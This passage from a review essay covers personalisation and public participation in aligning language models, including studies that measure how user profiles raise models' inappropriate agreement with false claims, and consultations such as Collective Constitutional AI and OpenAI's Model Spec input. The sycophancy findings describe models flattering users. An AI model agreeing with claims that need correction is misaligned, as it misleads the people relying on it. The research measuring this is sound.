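For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points, after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become more sycophantic when given a profile.

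The test uses a Reddit community's verdict as the correct answer, a weakness that matters particularly for minorities. Some of the dilemmas concern traditions and eating habits. If a user's religion or culture has different rules from the forum's majority, an answer that takes her side may be good personalisation, but the test would count it as sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid some of this problem by counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. Their grading scheme has a separate category for claims grounded in faith or values. They wrote 3,298 messages from synthetic users, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from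 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the message.

The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Adding the profile then raised inappropriate agreement by 3.9 points if the conversation was about mathematics, science and coding, and by 1.8 points if it was in keeping with the user's character. Without any profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent, so a user's choice of model probably matters more than whether she switches memory on. The rate was 34 per cent for users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement, compared with 14 per cent for those most open to it. This was a stress test with invented users and leading messages, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary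 use.

Some of models' tendency to agree with users may come from training. In Anthropic's HH dataset, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, Meta's dataset from five countries. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So which people a developer asks, and how it asks them, may affect how much a model flatters its users, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to credit the result to diverse recruitment alone.

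*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, distinguishes three kinds of sycophancy: accepting false facts, confirming memories the assistant doesn't hold, and deferring too much to the user's values. The first two are errors, but the third is much harder to define, because a person with uncommon values wants the assistant to take those values seriously, and someone has to decide how much deference is too much.

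### Whether agreement hardens opinions

Researchers worried about echo chambers before assistants had much memory. Jain and colleagues cite an early study in which people who used language models to look up political topics searched more selectively. In their own study, participants rated from 1 to 4 how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics matched their views. Giving the model a participant's chat history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could correctly infer a participant's politics, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than when it couldn't.

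These studies measured what people searched for and what models wrote, but not whether anyone's opinions changed. Hewitt and colleagues did measure opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' views were slightly more spread out after the policy conversations, though not significantly more so than in the group that talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Talking to a model therefore does not seem to bring opponents closer together the way talking to each other can.

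The evidence that profiles make many models more agreeable is therefore fairly good, but the claim that this hardens people's opinions is still a conjecture. Testing it would require following people for months, some with memory switched on and some without. The effect on people with rare views is especially hard to guess. An agreeable assistant may isolate them less than it would isolate someone whose friends all think alike, because they already meet plenty of disagreement elsewhere, but it may also become the one place where nobody contradicts them.

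### Stated views or long-term interests

A developer could try to reduce sycophancy by having the assistant consider what is good for the user in the long run, as a trustee would, instead of what she says she wants, as a delegate would. Fulay and colleagues tested both approaches on imaginary voters. The trustee moved towards expert opinion where experts agree, and towards the model's own default answers where they don't.

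Profiles furthest from the model's default changed the most, whether grouped by income or by party. On contested questions, agreement with the default rose from 54 to 76 per cent for profiles earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000. The benefit from expert knowledge was also unequal. On questions where experts broadly agree, agreement with them rose from 79 to 88 per cent for low-income profiles and from 68 to 87 per cent for Republican profiles. So the groups that gained a good deal from the experts' knowledge were also those whose own opinions the model most often replaced.

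On contested questions, the gap between trustee and delegate was 20 points for GPT-4o and 10 for its smaller version, so the more capable model did not solve this problem. Fulay and colleagues argue that a system that defers less to its users should tell them so. They also warn that if trustee-like systems become widespread, the companies that provide them could gain a great deal of power over people's decisions.

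The results suggest that a personal assistant should correct the user's facts but respect her values. Suppose a wheelchair user says that car-free streets always make a city easier to get around. That factual claim is wrong if a scheme removes the bay where her taxi stops. A good assistant would tell her so, even if her profile shows that she campaigns for such schemes. But it shouldn't replace her view of how much room cars deserve with its own. Many political questions mix facts and values too closely for this rule to settle them.

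### Where the limits should be

Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation changes the problem of disagreement but does not necessarily solve it. Instead of finding one answer for everybody, a developer has to decide whether and when to give different people different answers. Adapting a scientific explanation to a student's level is clearly helpful, but adapting it to a false belief can do harm. They point out that researchers working on recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos, have faced similar questions for years.

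Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three tiers of limits. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can lift, for example on illegal content. The companies that provide the models could add restrictions and requirements, and users would adapt whatever remained. Current products already resemble this arrangement, with employers and parents as an extra layer. The arrangement suits a private writing assistant well, because users can safely make most choices about their own drafts. It offers much less to people affected by a moderation system, where governments and companies make all the important decisions. A wheelchair user can change anything within the company's limits, but she has no say in what those limits are.

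## Participation with influence over the model

Some developers have asked the public what a model's defaults and limits should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from a "growing consensus" that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave. But in the schemes that companies have tried so far, the company has still made the final decisions.

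### From giving an opinion to sharing control

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) uses a scale of participation that Fernando Delgado and colleagues proposed in 2023. The scale runs from "transactional preference elicitation", where people state their preferences and the developer decides what to do with them, to a "transformative subversion of power dynamics", where participants take over decisions that used to belong to the developer. A wheelchair user who answers a survey about a transport assistant is near the first end. She would have more influence if she helped choose the questions, and more still if her organisation had a vote on whether to release the assistant. Her organisation would be at the far end if it owned the assistant.

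Delgado and colleagues don't rank these modes or think that full ownership should always be the goal. This seems right, since most people don't want to run a transport assistant and may be happy to answer a survey about one. The problem arises when organisers present a survey as something more. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2022 of "participation-washing", in which a project looks inclusive but takes people's cheap or free labour and gives them no real influence over the system.

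Peter and Devlin put all the recent attempts to collect more diverse preferences, including PRISM and the two schemes described next, at the consultative end of the scale.

### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, invited about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

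The organisers wanted a sample that matched the country on age, gender, income and region. But they invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter produced confused and off-topic statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, among other things, which left 275. These received at most about 139 votes each on average, of which a group making up 2 per cent of the participants would have cast fewer than three.

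Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept only the statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both. This stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. Suppose the groups contain 70 and 30 per cent of the voters, and 90 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second support a statement. It would win an ordinary vote with 69 per cent but fail under Anthropic's rule. The rule doesn't protect people who are spread across both groups, as wheelchair users may well have been. The public constitution asks for responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, but it could do so only because enough other people in both groups agreed.

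The rule also excludes statements on which participants disagreed. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the reverse, so neither statement went into the constitution. A model still has to answer questions on which these values conflict, and if the constitution offers no guidance, its answer will depend on what it learned elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two responses. They trained one small research model on the public constitution and another on the company's own. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of stereotyping, the public version was less biased on all nine social dimensions. Disability showed one of the two largest differences, which Anthropic thinks the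 public's emphasis on accessibility may explain. The effect of the public's principles may be larger than the experiment measured, because both models trained on the same prompts and some of the principles may not have been relevant to any of them.

Anthropic seems to have adopted only one of the public's new ideas in its later models. Peter and Devlin report that it adopted only one of the public's principles, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in 2024, mentions one addition from the project, a principle that encourages respect for disability rights. About half of the ideas in the public constitution were already in Anthropic's, so Claude's rules matched the public's wishes better than that number suggests.

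Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's current constitution with comments from external reviewers. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that publishing the constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviours the company intended and give useful feedback. Lawfare, a website about law and security, leaves open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

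*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, is more critical. It argues that the constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that a more thorough document appears to settle more of the questions that should stay open for public debate. This is a good objection to treating a company's document as a substitute for law, but it is less convincing as an objection to thoroughness, because people can dispute a detailed rule more easily than a vague one.

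### Discussion in small groups

Polis participants react to one another's statements but don't discuss them. STELA, a project led by Stevie Bergman of Google DeepMind, had 44 participants discuss in focus groups how language models should behave. Peter and Devlin describe the sessions as apparently well paid, with room for debate and self-expression. In a discussion, a wheelchair user can explain why a short answer about a station is useless to her, and somebody who preferred the short answer may change their mind. Lazar and Manuali feared that people would no longer be changed in this way if proxies voted for them.

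The researchers then merged the groups' views into one set of general rules, including that a model "should not pretend to know the user personally". Peter and Devlin object that rules meant for every situation may work badly for some uses. For example, a tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes arguably does know the user in a helpful way. Peter and Devlin also count STELA among the projects whose participants had no power over how a developer finally configured its models. A sample of 44 people can't show how common a view is, though it can reveal one that nobody had thought to include in a survey.

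### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input in future. In August 2025, *Collective alignment* reported on about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third in the United States. All could read English, but they could write in their native language.

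Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI looked for places where the rankings differed, and had both a researcher and a reasoning model draft changes to the document. Its internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

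The 80 per cent figure is an average, so agreement could be much lower in small groups. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among participants for future research. The company suggests that later work could produce several sets of defaults for people with different values.

Participants' views differed from the document mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience and includes an example in which the assistant should agree to criticise conversion therapy. It still prohibits political messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups, and it prohibits erotica by default. OpenAI's reviewers had worried that permissive rules might allow manipulation on a huge scale, which participants could not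 see when they judged one response at a time.

This is a reasonable ground for overriding people, but they had no chance to reply to it. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, so its interpretation may differ from what they meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may lag behind the text, so an adopted change may not reach the model immediately. It also says that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that staff from several departments approve the final version, considering public feedback among other things.

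In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same study, and released about 15,000 criteria for good responses. Some were prepared in advance and others were written by participants, who rated each one from −10 to 10. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. To score a response, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This gives a lone participant unusual weight. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since 10 × 1 = 5 × 2.

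The shorter list keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context, which the shorter list omits. In a follow-up with 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, both lists predicted which response a person would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time. Because the shorter list was almost as accurate, a developer who looks only at accuracy would have no reason to keep the criteria that only a few people care about.

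### Moving the decision away from the company

Peter and Devlin think the underlying problem is who controls alignment, and that better consultation would not solve it. Pre-training text contains many perspectives, and alignment determines which of them a model repeats and which it suppresses. Whoever controls alignment therefore controls what a great many people read, and the companies that can afford to align models are already powerful. A more inclusive dataset gives these companies better information but leaves them in charge. *Participation versus Scale* (2024), which Peter and Devlin cite, adds that public involvement in writing rules can give a company political legitimacy it hasn't earned.

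Peter and Devlin want to decentralise alignment through context, pluralism and participation. Context means deciding what a system is for and whom it affects before choosing whose values it should follow. Pluralism means leaving room for views that conflict. Participation means that the people concerned have some power over training and testing. Each requires different things in different uses, so Peter and Devlin work through two fictional examples.

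The first is a chatbot that informs voters before an election. People already ask commercial assistants about voting, which shifts some of the work of informing citizens from parties and public institutions to private, often foreign, companies. Peter and Devlin propose that a public or civic body build a dedicated system instead. If a voter asked about car-free streets, for example, the system would look up passages in a collection of trusted documents and the model would summarise them. The system would be Overton-pluralistic, setting out the range of party positions, the merits of opposing arguments and any common ground.

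Peter and Devlin would not adapt the advice to each voter's politics, because that could create echo chambers. RLHF narrows the range of what a model writes, but they would probably still use it to tune the model, because here it is an advantage if every voter gets a similar answer. Parties, citizens with different levels of political knowledge and independent monitors would help design the system. These groups would have to reach a workable consensus, and if they couldn't, a central authority would decide. Peter and Devlin reject the more decentralised option of letting each party run its own chatbot, also because of echo chambers.

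"Decentralising" in this example means moving control from a global company to national institutions, which still concentrates considerable power. A wheelchair user benefits because she can complain to a public body and vote against the politicians responsible for it. But if no party has a policy on dropped kerbs, a system that summarises party positions will not mention them. To get them included, she would need the right to add a document to the trusted collection, or the help of an organisation that had that right. A government might also be tempted to tilt the advice in its own favour, and preventing this depends largely on the monitors. Peter and Devlin also think RLHF may be affordable only for wealthier democracies.

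### Models that communities adapt themselves

The computer scientist Kush Varshney has proposed going further. Varshney considers most commercial customisation superficial, because users can adjust a model only within the company's own moral framework. In the alternative, which Peter and Devlin describe, a community trains a small add-on for a shared base model. The technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and for each table W that the community wants to adapt, it trains two thin tables, B and A, and uses

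W′ = W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. This makes the add-on much cheaper to train and store. It also works best with an openly available model, which a community can download and adapt without asking the developer's permission.

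Peter and Devlin's second example applies this to video game characters. A community would train an add-on that reflects how its members talk and what they value, then license it to game studios. If a storyline demeaned them, they could withdraw the licence. Te Hiku Media's control over its Māori recordings gives a community similar bargaining power. Unlike the voters, the communities in this example don't have to agree with each other, because each decides only how it is portrayed.

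Peter and Devlin criticise Varshney for presenting add-ons as a solution for every use. They also warn that an add-on may reduce a community to a simplified version of itself. Nobody has yet shown that an add-on can make up for the base model's biases. Like personalisation, an add-on does not change the default answers that everyone else gets.

### Responsibility and common limits

Developers have a strong argument for keeping control of their models. The company that releases a model may be held liable for the harm it causes, while a panel of volunteers will not. Some rules also have to apply to everyone. A community's vote would not entitle it to help with building weapons, for example. Peter and Devlin accept a version of this argument. They say that treating every community's morality as equally valid could justify oppression, and that groups that advocate violence should arguably not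 get a platform.

The reply justifies less control than companies keep. OpenAI divides its Model Spec into hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. Responsibility for these is a good reason for a company to have a veto, but a much weaker reason for it to make the final decision on how an assistant describes wheelchair users to people who have never met one. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules higher in the hierarchy, but it also makes the decisions about the defaults.

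### Minorities within minorities

Giving a community power over a model raises the question of who within the community holds that power. Political theorists use the term "minorities within minorities" for people whose own minority group may outvote or ignore them. Suppose an organisation of disabled people trains an add-on for a transport assistant, and 90 per cent of its members use wheelchairs while 10 per cent are blind. The wheelchair users want every kerb at crossings to be level with the road, but many of the blind members rely on the edge of the kerb to tell where the pavement ends. If the organisation takes a majority vote, the wheelchair users' preferences will override those of the blind members, just as the majority's preferences override those of wheelchair users in a pooled reward model. The result will also appear to have more authority because disabled people made the decision.

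Peter and Devlin answer that a dissenting subgroup can leave and train its own add-on. In their example, bankers who dislike how other bankers portray themselves set up "bankers for Bitcoin". This works fairly well for characters in a game, which can include both kinds of banker, but it can't help with a kerb, which can have only one height. Each split also leaves a group with less data, money and technical skill, and the subgroups with the least of these will find it hardest to leave. Peter and Devlin concede that many communities lack the resources to train an add-on at all.

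A developer cannot make up for missing subgroups by combining add-ons for the broader groups they belong to. For example, older working-class people may be wary of authority for reasons that neither older people nor working-class people share as a whole. Peter and Devlin warn that developers could combine an "elderly" add-on with a "working class" add-on and use the result as a reason not to involve anyone who is both.

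The other danger is a self-appointed spokesperson. A company that wants a quick agreement may prefer to deal with whoever replies, and that person may have no mandate from the group. One safeguard is to ask how the organisation chose its representatives, whether members can replace them, and whether it publishes dissenting opinions along with its decision. These are ordinary questions for a trade union or a charity, but they favour groups that already have institutions.

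### The cost of taking part

Participation takes time, and small groups have fewer people to share the work. Suppose ten developers each need half a day a year from 100 wheelchair users. If 500 wheelchair users in a city are willing to help, each will have to give a full day. If the developers needed the same amount of time from a pool of 50,000 other residents, only one in fifty would have to give half a day. The wheelchair users may also gain nothing if the developers ignore their work, so Sloane and colleagues' warning about free labour matters most for the groups that developers are most keen to include.

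Paying people helps, but paid participants may say what the client wants to hear, as annotators sometimes do. Developers could also share results, so that a group has to explain only once why lifts matter, but they would need the group's permission for each new use. For many people, the best arrangement is probably for a small body they trust to take part on their behalf, with the right to be consulted and enough money to do the work properly.

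### Who has authority over the result

The table applies the tests of authorisation and contestability to each scheme. The last two rows describe proposals that nobody has yet tested.

| Scheme | Did participants authorise the rules? | Could they contest the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Partly: they voted on statements, which Anthropic then merged and rewrote | Only by voting during the exercise |
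| STELA | Partly: they discussed rules, which the researchers then combined | In discussion, but not over any released model |
| OpenAI's consultation | Hardly: they ranked responses, and OpenAI inferred the rules | No: OpenAI did not show them the final proposals |
| Public voting-advice system | Yes, through parties and citizens' representatives | Yes, if the monitors are independent |
| Community add-on | Yes, if the community decides fairly | Yes, by withdrawing the licence |

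Among the schemes tried, Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to authorisation, because its participants voted on sentences that resemble the final rules. But they could authorise only the use of their own opinions, because nobody chose them to act for other Americans or for Claude's users elsewhere. None of the three completed schemes meets the test of contestability, since no participant could make a company reconsider.

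A company could partly meet that test without giving up its veto over dangerous behaviour. It could send the final wording back to the participants, tell them which of their proposals it rejected and why, and commit to a second review whenever a set share of any affected group objects. Sending the wording back is clearly feasible, since 685 of OpenAI's original participants returned for the follow-up study. Committing to a second review would be a bigger concession, because a small group could force the company to reconsider a rule that most people are happy with.
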